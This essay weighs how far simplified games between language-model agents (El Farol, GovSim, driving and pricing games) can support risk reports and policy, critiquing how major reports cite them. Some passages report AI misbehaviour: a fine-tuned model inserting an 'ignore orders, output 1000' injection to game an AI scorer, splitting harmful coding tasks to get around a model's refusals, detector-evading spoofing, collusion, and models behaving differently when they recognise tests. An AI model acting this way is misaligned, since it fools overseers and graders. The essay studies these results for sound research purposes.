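# How Much Weight Simplified Games Between AI Agents Should Carry in Risk Reports and Policy

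## What agent-game experiments are and what they can be evidence for

An agent-game experiment places several AI agents in a simplified game and records what they do. Most of the agents today run on large language models, and the games represent situations in which many agents may interact, such as requesting time on the same server, drawing on the same fishery, setting prices in the same market, or steering two states through a military crisis. Economists and political scientists have run such games with human volunteers and simple computer programs for decades. The AI version appeals to researchers because they can run a game in an afternoon, before anyone has deployed the agents whose behaviour it might predict. Risk reports and policy papers cite the results, and their readers have to decide how much weight to give a few hundred rounds of play.

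A stylised game is an experiment in which agents repeatedly choose among a few actions under fixed rules and payoffs that represent a real situation. Its results start to matter for policy when someone uses them to draw conclusions about a deployed population, meaning many AI agents that act for different users or firms in real systems.

### One round of a game

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*, turns it into an agent. The harness writes the prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action and feeds the outcome into the next prompt, with no person in between. A language-model agent thus receives a situation, chooses an action and gets feedback, in a game or in real software. "Chooses" describes the agent's output and implies nothing human-like underneath,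 a caution that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give about "plan" and "reason" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

Suppose ten booking agents, each working for a different traveller, need the same airline server, which can handle six requests a minute. This example is invented, but *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a real game of similar shape. Each round, every agent's prompt states the number of agents, the limit of six, the goal of earning as many points as possible over 100 rounds, and the request counts for the last five minutes (8, 5, 9, 7, 4). The agent must reply SEND or WAIT, and it cannot see the other replies or exchange messages. A request that gets through earns one point, a request in an overloaded minute loses one, and waiting earns nothing. In this round, nine agents produce some version of the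 argument that the last minute was quiet, so now is a good time to send. Their nine requests overload the server and it fails, so each of them loses a point, while the tenth agent's score doesn't change. The software running the game then adds the 9 to the history and drops the oldest count before starting the next round.

That last step is a design decision. The model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent "remembers" only what the experimenters put back into the prompt. If they include ten minutes of history instead of five, they are in effect testing a different agent. Replies also involve random sampling, so the same set-up can produce different results from one run to the next.

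### The games that recur

The booking game is a capacity-sharing game, in which using a resource benefits a player only if not too many others use it in the same round. It is also called the El Farol game, after a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes the economist Brian Arthur's original version, in which people decide every week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only up to a certain attendance. No forecasting rule can work for everybody, because if all the players forecast an empty bar, they will all go and fill it.

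In harvesting games, the resource carries over from round to round. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation platform in which agents fish a lake, graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute. The resource regrows unless the agents take so much that it collapses for good. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five copies of the same model play for twelve simulated months, with a phase for harvesting and a phase for discussion. The booking agents, by contrast, cannot talk to each other.

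In a pricing game, two or more sellers each post a price, see the others' prices, receive a profit calculated from a formula for customer demand, and post again. Experimenters watch whether prices settle above the competitive level without anyone telling the sellers to collude.

In crisis games, models play the leaders of rival states. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a 2026 game by Payne in which leading models faced each other through a nuclear crisis over many turns. The security dilemma is a simpler, related game in which one side arms to protect itself and frightens the other into arming too. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a repeated version.

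The model represents different actors in different games, and it is not always clear from the papers which actor is meant. A booking agent in a game represents a real booking agent, possibly the same model with better tools. A model playing a president might represent a president or a future AI adviser to one, and each interpretation needs its own justification. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* presents its results as a proof of concept for the method and explicitly does not generalise them to the behaviour of states.

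### Baselines

Say that the server overloads in 70 of the 100 rounds. Whether that is bad depends on the baseline, the behaviour with which one compares the agents. The crudest is a weighted coin. If every agent ignored the history and sent a request with probability 0.6, to match six places for ten agents, the chance of seven or more requests in a minute would be

P(overload) = Σₖ₌₇¹⁰ C(10, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.38.

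Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of ten. The language models do much worse than chance, but the same 70% seems restrained compared with ten agents that always send and so overload the server every minute.

Game theorists often compare play with an equilibrium, a pattern in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. The booking game has more than one equilibrium. Six agents can always send while four always wait, in which case the server never fails. Alternatively, all ten can send with the same probability, about 0.61, in which case the server fails in about 40% of minutes. A paper that measures distance from equilibrium in such a game should state which equilibrium it uses.

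Omitting the baseline is worse. In the Kolkata restaurant game, which is similar to El Farol, each of many diners picks one of equally many restaurants, and a restaurant serves its diner only if nobody else turns up. Polenakis and colleagues report that purely random choice feeds about 37% of a large crowd, while learning agents reach 50 to 80%. An experimenter who saw 40% of diners fed and had no baseline might interpret that as cooperation.

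Comparing AI agents with human players costs more than comparing them with a formula, but it shows whether a failure is peculiar to machines. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of an idealised race to develop AI, compares language models with both game theory and people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a match at the group level does not guarantee a match between individual players. For organisations that test their own systems, Reid and colleagues add two practical comparisons, a single agent doing the job alone and the system's own record at launch.

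### Evidential weight and the four kinds of claim

Evidential weight is how much a result should change a reasonable person's confidence in a stated claim. A large change can still leave confidence low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a positive test for a rare disease, which raises the probability that the patient has the disease but may still leave it small. With made-up figures, if one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test flags 99% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, a positive result raises the probability from 0.1% to about 2%. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

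How much a game can show depends on the claim being tested. A possibility claim is that a kind of failure can occur at all, for instance that language-model agents can together overload a server even when their prompts state its limit. One overloaded round is enough to establish this, provided the software recorded it correctly and it happens again on a rerun. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a model into misbehaviour. A reproduced failure shows that the model is capable of it, but a clean record is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of it. The booking game establishes something fairly modest, though, since deciding by coin flip overloads the server too. The result should change the minds only of people who thought agents would stay under the limit once they were told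 it, as some designers may have assumed.

A mechanism claim also explains why the result occurred. The agents may overload the server because they are copies of one model, read the same history and reach the same conclusion at the same moment. The 70 overloads are consistent with that explanation, but also with the agents miscounting, or with the phrase "as many points as possible" making them more likely to choose SEND. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to change one thing at a time, for example by mixing the models, showing each agent a different stretch of history or rewording the goal.

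A trivial change to a prompt can greatly alter how a model plays. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They wrote the same persona in different formats, such as plain prose and a table. The same change in format moved the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Reproducing a known human pattern does not remove this concern, because a model may do so for the wrong reason, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) warns about simulations of business decisions.

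A rate claim gives a frequency or severity in deployment, such as booking agents overloading airline servers in 70% of minutes, in 7%, or once a year. The game provides very little evidence for such a claim. The deployed rate is the share of minutes in which enough agents want the server at once to make an overload possible, multiplied by the share of those minutes in which they do overload it. The experimenter set the first share to 100% by writing the rules. If demand is that high in only one real minute out of 500, the 70% falls to about one minute in 700, and the game provides no evidence about how often demand is that high. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar correction for chatbot tests, weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real conversations. After this weighting, two categories with similar refusal rates differed by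 an order of magnitude.

The second number is also unreliable. Each round feeds into the next, so 100 rounds from one run amount to far fewer than 100 independent observations, and Ye and colleagues use whole runs as the unit in their statistics. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the simulation's shortcomings. That seems sensible for rare failures in a realistic simulation, but in the booking game a factor of two would predict overloads in an impossible 140% of minutes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that findings from simulated settings can reveal plausible ways for a failure to happen but do not directly estimate how common it is in deployment.

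Finally, an intervention claim holds that a stated measure would reduce the failure. Suppose the server's operator proposes to block a random share of requests. The experimenter can play half the runs with blocking and half without, and if there are fewer overloads with blocking, the measure works in the game. This test does not require knowing why the agents crowd together, so an intervention claim can be supported without a mechanism claim. But a real agent can resend a blocked request at once, or its owner can run three copies of it, and the game allows neither. Ye and colleagues, who write about simulations of human societies, reserve their highest standard of checking for claims about policies and interventions because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

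### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is whether an experiment's design supports its conclusion about its own setting. If the experimenter runs the unblocked games in March and the blocked ones in April, and the provider updates the model in between, the update rather than the blocking may have caused the fall in overloads. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such updates among the threats to trials that measure how AI access affects people, and recommends fixing the model version. The same advice applies to games.

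Construct validity is whether the quantity that experimenters measure is the thing they say it stands for. If a paper reported the share of SEND replies as "recklessness", it would also count replies from an agent that had misread the history and believed the server was idle. That agent is confused, which calls for a different remedy. To guard against this, *Humans Are More Diverse* checks, before discussing strategy, that the game software applies the rules correctly, and then tests whether an agent can recall the rules, rebuild the current state and work out the result of a move. These tests showed that an agent can recall the rules correctly and still lose track of the state. The paper also cautions that the game's two moves, named SAFE and UNSAFE, do not measure a model's safety in general.

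External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources. The booking-agent experiment omits features that could change its result in either direction. Real agents can retry, which would make overloads worse, and real servers can queue requests, which might eliminate them. Without further evidence, nobody knows whether the experiment overstates or understates the problem, or by how much.

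Limited external validity is also the most common weakness in related research on loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of whether developers might lose the ability to predict or steer their AI systems, and found none with high external validity. They call the danger "weakly plausible" and stress that this is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They add that responsible experiments on the most dangerous abilities may be unable to reach high external validity, so a poor rating can reflect limits on what researchers can safely test rather than an absence of danger.

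### Forecasts, infrastructure and regulation

People use game results in three ways, each of which depends on different claims. One is forecasting how often and how badly populations of agents will fail, which requires a claim about rates. Forecasting real-world behavior from tests is a problem well beyond games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between how models perform in evaluations before release and how they perform in the real world.

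Designers of the infrastructure through which agents will interact, such as queues, request limits and messaging rules, can act on weaker evidence. An engineer who learns that identical agents may crowd a server can add a queue without knowing how often the crowding would happen, and can remove it if it proves useless. Reid and colleagues propose starting with simulation, then moving to isolated tests under realistic constraints, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring, so that later stages can correct a wrong guess based on a game.

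Regulators' rules bind firms that had no part in the experiment, and a mistaken rule can be hard to withdraw. But regulators cannot always wait for reliable estimates of rates. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI already lists loss of control among the risks that need assessment. Uuk and colleagues advise against requiring the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk, because a danger with a complicated causal structure may look less well supported than an equally great danger with a simple one.

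## How risk reports and government-backed assessments cite game results

Officials deciding what to do about AI agents will often read about a game experiment in a risk report that summarizes the whole paper in a few sentences. If the summary changes "this can happen" to "this will happen", the care taken in the original experiment no longer helps them much.

The fullest treatment of risks from groups of AI agents is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, covers similar risks. Two broader documents have government backing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advice from a panel of nominees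 from over 30 countries and international organisations. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) and its companion report on managing the risks of agents followed a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*.

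### What the case studies are there to support

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way (miscoordination), agents with different goals may reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others (conflict), and agents may cooperate where people want them to compete (collusion). Seven risk factors, such as private information and competitive pressure, make these failures more likely. Hammond and colleagues include thirteen case studies to ground their account in more than speculation.

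Three of the thirteen are historical: petrol pricing in Germany, the 2010 Flash Crash, and automated weapons systems such as the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which could launch a nuclear strike if the leadership was incapacitated. Seven summarise published research. The remaining three are experiments run for the report, partly at a hackathon in 2023.

Four of the published studies are stylised games or close to it: the GovSim commons, a military simulation with eight rival states, a social dilemma played over several generations of agents, and a trading simulation. The report's own driving experiment is borderline, because the agents choose among a few moves but receive no payoffs and do not play repeatedly. The other experiments test what models can do, such as hiding messages in ordinary text or passing malicious instructions from agent to agent.

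Most of the claims based on the games are about what is possible, and most of the wording reflects that. The trading case study, "AI Agents Can Learn to Manipulate Financial Markets", describes an agent that learned to distort a financial benchmark when rewarded only for profit. In a partly reassuring result from the same case study, Wang and Wellman found that a trader could adapt spoofing, a known tactic for misleading other traders, to get past steadily improving detectors, but that the adapted version worked less well. Hammond and colleagues comment that better spoofing strategies could still emerge, which is a fair point about whether manipulation can occur at all. But an estimate of how much manipulation would survive good detectors should give the lost effectiveness more weight than they do.

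Hammond and colleagues title their case study on social dilemmas "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", which overstates the results because cooperation stayed high in one of the three populations. In the underlying study, Vallinder and Hughes had populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents play over several generations, with later agents inheriting strategies that had worked. According to the case study, the Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout, the GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini populations were often below 60%. A few pages later, Hammond and colleagues describe the same study more accurately, as preliminary evidence that some models respond to pressures towards cooperation much more than others.

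They also read the differences as a sign that models have different "dispositions", which is a claim about what causes the differences. Five runs per model with one set of instructions can't establish that. Ye and colleagues found sensitivity to prompt format, so the instructions may also have contributed to the differences.

Hammond and colleagues also make a claim about why the commons collapses. They write that when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more, and the resource collapses in a cascade. That may well be right, but the survival rate they quote doesn't show it, because agents that miscalculated how fast fish breed would also empty the lake.

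The capability tests are easier to interpret. Jones and colleagues, for example, gave harmful programming tasks to a capable model that refuses such requests and a weaker one that doesn't. Either model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but splitting the task between them raised this to 43%. The models did what people worry about, so nobody has to argue that a move in a game represents it. How often real attackers would do this is still unknown.

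Hammond and colleagues do not overstate their evidence in their chapter on emergent agency, the idea that a group of agents might acquire goals or abilities that no member has. The chapter contains no case study, and they state in a footnote that they know of no example among advanced AI agents. They are less careful in their overview table, which lists the Jones experiment as a case of emergent agency. In the chapter itself, they seem to use that experiment as an example of accumulation, which they contrast with emergence. Anyone who relied on the table would therefore count the experiment as evidence of emergent agency, though the chapter does not appear to treat it that way.

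### The driving experiment

The report's first case study is an experiment in which two AI drivers must let an ambulance through. The experimenters started from an American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and an Indian one of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 turned each convention into a set of questions and answers, which people reviewed. The experimenters then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, training each further on a different set.

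They then ran 40 simulations on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. In each one, GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, described the scene to both drivers, and each replied with a single move, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A simulation counted as a failure if the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of the 40, or 77.5%. Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in 2, or 5%.

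Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large. If the simulations were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62 to 88% for the fine-tuned pair and 1 to 17% for the ordinary pair. So the training made a difference in this setting, but it is harder to say what else anyone can learn from the result, because the experimenters had trained one driver to go right and the other left.

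Under those instructions, drivers that follow their rules correctly will fail to let the ambulance through, so the nine simulations in which it got through need more explaining than the 31 in which it didn't. Suppose, as a simplification, that a clash happens exactly when both drivers follow their training, and that each does so independently with probability q. Then q² = 0.775, and q is about 0.88. On that assumption, the 77.5% failure rate mostly measures how well the fine-tuning worked. Better training would have pushed the rate towards 100%, but that wouldn't show that the drivers had become worse at coordinating.

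Hammond and colleagues also report no results for two drivers trained on the same convention, which would help isolate the cause of the failures. If two American-trained drivers had failed in, say, 3 of 40 simulations, then the opposed conventions clearly caused most of the test pair's failures. If they had failed in 20, the fine-tuning itself must have damaged something, perhaps the models' ability to take account of the other car. The ordinary GPT-3.5 pair can't settle this, because it had neither the extra training nor the conflicting conventions.

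As evidence about deployment, the 77.5% figure has the same problem as the overload rate in the booking game. The experimenters put two drivers with opposite conventions on the same road every time. On real roads, the law sets a convention for each place, and a company that sold Indian-trained cars in Ohio would presumably notice that they followed the wrong one. If, hypothetically, such a meeting made up one ambulance encounter in 10,000, the rate would fall from 77.5% to about one blocked ambulance in 13,000 encounters.

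Hammond and colleagues draw two conclusions in the case study. The first is that agents can miscoordinate even when they share objectives. This is true, but one could have worked it out from the instructions without running the experiment. The second is that agents meeting for the first time cannot always declare which convention they follow. The experiment doesn't test this, because the reported procedure gave the drivers no chance to declare anything. Letting each driver send one short message would have tested it.

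The result is useful as a demonstration. A developer who tested either driver alone, against the rules of its own country, would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when the two share a road. This is a good reason to test agents in pairs and groups. The same reasoning applies to less obvious conventions which no law settles, such as which of two booking agents should retry first. Hammond and colleagues expect such miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are more worried about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse.

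### Caveats that stay in the appendix

The report's appendix warns that the driving experiment's simple design "may not reflect real-world cases", in which cars have complicated sensors and steer continuously. The case study itself, forty pages earlier, states that the results "quantified a significant coordination failure" between "two frontier models". But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was well behind the frontier when the report came out in February 2025.

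The main text also describes another of the authors' own experiments more strongly than the appendix does. In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the ten questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The appendix presents this result as "suggesting" that repeated rewriting can amplify errors and biases, while the main text presents it as "demonstrating" this.

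The weaker verb is the right one, but the claim is still too broad. The case study is titled "Transmission Through AI Networks Can Spread Falsities and Bias", yet its experiment doesn't separate falsehoods from omissions. A wrong answer may mean that the rewritten article contains a falsehood, or only that a joke version left out a date. The questions also did not measure bias. For that, the case study cites in a footnote a separate experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, which found that such chains can reinforce gender stereotypes. There is no human baseline either, and eight human editors would probably lose some facts too.

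The third home-made experiment is about AI overseers, which are models that check other models. The experimenters fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned phrases that can manipulate a language model, such as an instruction to ignore its orders and output 1000. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. About 4% of the reviews contained the attack and got a score of 1000 when the model was told that another language model would do the scoring, and none did when it was told that a human would.

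The case study calls these attacks "unprompted", which is correct only in the sense that no prompt asked for them. The training documents supplied the attack, much as the traffic rules supplied the collision. But when asked for the lowest possible score, the model adapted the phrase to get −1000, which none of its training examples had shown. This supports the claim that a model can adapt an attack it has learned, which was not built into the set-up, and the driving experiment has no comparable result.

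### One study, two reports

Two reports, one by Hammond and colleagues and one by Darius and colleagues, cite the GovSim experiment and quote a survival rate of 54%, meaning the share of runs in which the agents did not exhaust the resource. Darius and colleagues report that even the best of fifteen models fell short of 54%, and that smaller models failed within the first few cycles. Hammond and colleagues write that the most advanced models achieved only 54%, "meaning that in nearly half of all cases" the resource collapsed. If 54% is the ceiling, the fifteen models together must have failed considerably more often than "nearly half" the time, so this summary understates the failures.

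Hammond and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion, inferring that without additional protections such systems "may" replicate or accelerate the tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible use ruins a shared resource. Darius and colleagues write that the results "demonstrate clearly" that interacting AI systems cannot be trusted by default to share resources they need to survive.

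How serious this is depends on what "by default" means. If it means only that nobody should assume a group of agents will share sensibly until someone has checked, one well-documented collapse is enough to support the sentence.

A reader could also take it as a finding about interacting AI systems in general, including future models and the specialised controllers that run the electricity grids in the report's own scenarios. Results from fifteen language models in three scenarios can't support such a broad claim. The strongest models named, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were also more than a year and a half old when the report appeared in December 2025.

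Someone who reads both reports may also count the same evidence twice, because their agreement about shared resources rests on one experiment. Darius and colleagues describe Hammond and colleagues' report as the closest to their own and say that they generalise many of its risks. If a reader initially gives the claim about shared resources a 20% chance of being true and the experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3, counting the experiment once raises the probability to about 43%. Counting it twice wrongly raises the probability to about 69%.

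Elsewhere, Darius and colleagues strengthen their claim within a single paragraph. Under the heading "Lack of System-Level Safety", they first say that some systems "may" develop unsafe behaviour from individually safe agents, but they conclude that ensuring the safety of individual decisions "does not produce safe collective behaviour". Their main evidence is a study by Erisken and colleagues, which found that one cannot predict how a group of language models will behave by adding up how each behaves alone. Darius and colleagues treat this finding as a measure of danger, but a group can be hard to predict and still be safe, or even safer than its members.

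Darius and colleagues give another example in their section on electricity markets. Paudel and Das simulated competing operators of charging stations for electric cars, using algorithms that learn prices by trial and error, and computed a "Tacit Collusion Index" between 0.14 and 0.45. Darius and colleagues call this "clear evidence" that pricing algorithms can induce moderate collusion in energy markets. "Can" and "moderate" are appropriate, but the sentence applies a result from a simulated market to real ones. Darius and colleagues also don't say what a competitive market, or one with human sellers, would score on the index, so it is hard to tell how much collusion 0.45 represents.

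Darius and colleagues cite the litigation over RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, as an empirical example, and they correctly describe the claims as allegations. The case illustrates only part of their explanation. They compare collusion in the energy market to a hub with spokes, in which one vendor's algorithm passes common pricing rules to competing firms. The allegations that landlords shared sensitive data and pricing recommendations through RealPage fit that comparison. But the paper then describes a different process, in which rival algorithms track one another's prices and gradually learn that raising prices is profitable. Even if a court found every allegation true, that would not show whether independent algorithms learn to collude.

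Darius and colleagues overstate mostly when they report other people's experiments, and are much more careful about their own scenarios. They describe the whole study as exploratory and say they assume that AI agents are present at various levels of the electricity grid. They also say that their account of herding among trading agents does not imply that mature agents would follow prices blindly forever.

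Pictures can also strengthen a claim. Hammond and colleagues describe the military simulation with restraint, saying it raises "critical concerns" and "urgent questions", but they illustrate it with a screenshot of a planning tool from the defence company Palantir. According to the caption, the demonstration used GPT-NeoX-20B. The case study does not say whether this was one of the five models in the simulation. The tool answers a human user's questions, whereas each model in the simulation ran a country. Readers have to work out for themselves how the game result relates to the real product.

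### From citation to recommendation

The table below sets some of these citations next to the recommendations that go with them. It includes one study of people, for comparison.

| Document | Claim | Study cited | Kind of study | Hedge | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate | Their driving experiment | Simulation with a built-in conflict | "may not reflect real-world cases", in the appendix | Communication protocols where safety is critical |
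| Hammond and colleagues | Agents may exhaust shared resources | GovSim | Stylised game | "may" | Research on incentives and governance for agents |
| Hammond and colleagues | Models escalate military crises | Rivera and colleagues | Stylised game | "raises critical concerns" | Keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions |
| Hammond and colleagues | Changing the tick size can hinder collusion | Cartea and colleagues | Study of trading algorithms | "may" | Change the tick size, in an unclear direction |
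| Darius and colleagues | Agents cannot be trusted by default with shared resources | GovSim | Stylised game | None: "demonstrate clearly" | None; an entry in a list of risks |
| Darius and colleagues | Pricing algorithms can collude in energy markets | Paudel and Das | Simulated market | "can", "moderate" | None; an entry in a list of risks |
| Bengio and colleagues, International AI Safety Report | Using AI may weaken people's skills | A study of clinicians | Study in real clinics | Research is "nascent" | None, as a matter of policy |
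| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Groups of agents need to be stable | Research and industry practice | Mixed | "ongoing research" | One of ten principles for managing agents |

Hammond and colleagues mostly ask for measures that weak evidence can justify. They want research funding, tests that involve several agents at once, and better records of which systems depend on which. They say it remains to be seen what restrictions on developing or deploying groups of agents should contain and whether such restrictions are feasible. They also say new methods are needed to find out how likely and how severe the risks are, which implies that their thirteen cases do not provide rates.

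The report calls for studies of how well tests and simulations match real-world deployments, which is its most useful recommendation for anyone who wants to rely on games later. It says this is difficult because a simulation has to be faithful enough to make predictions and simple enough to analyse, and because running a large population of the best models costs too much. It suggests training smaller models to imitate the larger ones in a narrow domain, and feeding simulations with data from agents already in use.

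The tick-size entry shows what can go wrong when a policy chapter cites a technical result. The tick size is the smallest step by which a price can change. Hammond and colleagues' chapter on collusion cites Cartea and colleagues as showing that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion between algorithms. Their governance chapter cites the same work to suggest that reducing the tick size may weaken incentives to collude. Perhaps both claims hold under different conditions, but the report gives none. Even with the hedge "may", a regulator who read only the governance chapter could end up doing the opposite of what the earlier chapter supports.

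The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes no specific policy recommendations. It aims to set out the evidence for policymakers who face what it calls an evidence dilemma, having to act before the evidence is in. Its chapter on human autonomy is about people using chatbots, not groups of agents, but the way it cites studies would also suit game results. It reports that one randomised experiment had 2,784 participants, and that a study of 666 people found only an association between heavy AI use and lower critical thinking scores. It also reports that clinicians in one study were about 6% worse at spotting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced, and adds that this research is young and needs further support. A separate passage lists the gaps in the evidence. The chapter describes the possibility that many small losses of autonomy could add up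 to wider social disruption as highly speculative, and says that nobody has methods to measure it.

The same chapter reports a rate for a known population. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people a week, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis. The chapter states that this figure does not show that chatbots cause the crises. The games in Hammond and colleagues' case studies cannot provide a comparable rate because they have no known population to use as a denominator.

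Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Their concern is that dangerous abilities could escape detection, and the same problem affects games. A lake with five fishermen and a monthly quota is easy to recognise as an experiment. A model that recognises it might cooperate more than it would in real use, or it might treat the experiment as a game to win, so the direction of the error is unknown.

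The Singapore Consensus states that it is a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document, but its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. These include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), human oversight and multi-agent stability. Bengio and colleagues say in the summary that the evidence behind the ten varies considerably and that practices for groups of agents are still being researched. The list itself gives multi-agent stability as number six without this warning, so a standards body that copied only the list would leave the warning out.

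Their research priorities fit the evidence better. They include adversarial tests with several agents working together, benchmarks that close the gap between measured and real-world reliability, and ways to monitor groups of agents after deployment. They also include infrastructure that identifies agents, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent that took it. If records of this kind existed, researchers could compare them with the same models' behavior in games.

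## A capacity-sharing experiment with language models, examined in full

The booking example is modeled on an experiment by Mori and Johnson. Their main result was that more capable language models overloaded a shared resource more often than less capable ones, and both did worse than coin flips. The experiment is small enough that a reader can check much of it by hand, and doing so changes how the result should be interpreted.

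### The game and its results

Three or four agents (N) share a resource that can serve only one or two of them at a time (its capacity, C). In each round, every agent either requests a unit or holds back, and the resource overloads if the number of requests, A, is greater than C. As in the booking example, each agent sees N, C and recent attendance, is told to earn as much as possible, and cannot communicate with the others. Nobody tells the agents that the other players are language models.

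An agent that requests a unit earns +1 if A ≤ C and −1 if A > C, and an agent that holds back earns the opposite. The payoff for holding back is unusual because in the classical El Farol game, as Polenakis and colleagues define it, staying at home earns nothing whatever the others do. Under Mori and Johnson's rule, a booking agent that waited would gain a point each time the server failed and lose one each time it didn't.

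Mori and Johnson also gave each agent one of six personalities. They told the optimist to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded, and the pessimist to assume that everyone else would turn up. The other four are risk-averse, contrarian, trend-follower and neutral, which adds nothing to the prompt. In some runs the software flipped an agent's final choice 15% of the time to add randomness. The experiment had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds and 154 agent instances, counting a model again each time it played.

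The main comparison has four agents and a capacity of two. The large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the small ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. If every agent instead requested the resource at random with probability C/N, here one half, three or four requests would overload it in 5 of the 16 equally likely cases, or 31.25%.

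On this basis, Mori and Johnson warn against leaving real-time control to language models where overloads are dangerous. They prefer random requests at a calibrated rate. A language model could still set the rate while ordinary software makes the random draw. They add that smaller models may be safer, but they want a properly matched comparison first.

The researchers acknowledge most of the experiment's weaknesses. They varied N, C, model size, personality and the source of randomness across the runs, so something other than model size may explain the gap between large and small models. They give no confidence intervals, and real infrastructure has far more than four users. They also accept that different prompt wording or a newer model version could change the results.

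The first of these weaknesses is serious. In groups of three large models with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% when all three were risk-averse to 89% when all three were optimists. Personality alone therefore changed overload by 64 percentage points, while the gap between the large and small models was 18.7 points. Mori and Johnson say the size comparison used matched personality prompts, but they later list different personality mixes as a possible confound. A somewhat more optimistic mix in the large-model runs could produce the whole gap.

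The size categories are also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as small although it is a year newer than GPT-4 Turbo, which counts as large.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Random choice at C/N makes average demand equal to capacity, which is a sensible target for whoever runs the resource. But the agents were told to maximise their own payoff, not to avoid overloads. Suppose three of the four agents flip fair coins. If the fourth requests, it wins when at most one other agent requests, which happens half the time. If it holds back, it wins only when all three others request, which happens one time in eight. To maximise its payoff, it would therefore request every time.

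The baseline is therefore not an equilibrium of the game. To find one in which all four agents behave alike, let each request with probability p, independently of the others. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three also requests, and holding back wins if all three do. In equilibrium, the two choices must win equally often:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

This simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. The chance of an overload is then 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 56.8%, slightly above the small models' 53.8%.

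So the small models overloaded the resource 53.8% of the time, about as often as self-interested players would if they had worked out the game and could not coordinate. That rate is therefore no sign of poor reasoning. The small models may not have worked out the game, though, since a mix of cautious and optimistic personalities could produce the same rate by accident. The large models' 72.5% is still well above the equilibrium, but by 16 points instead of 41.

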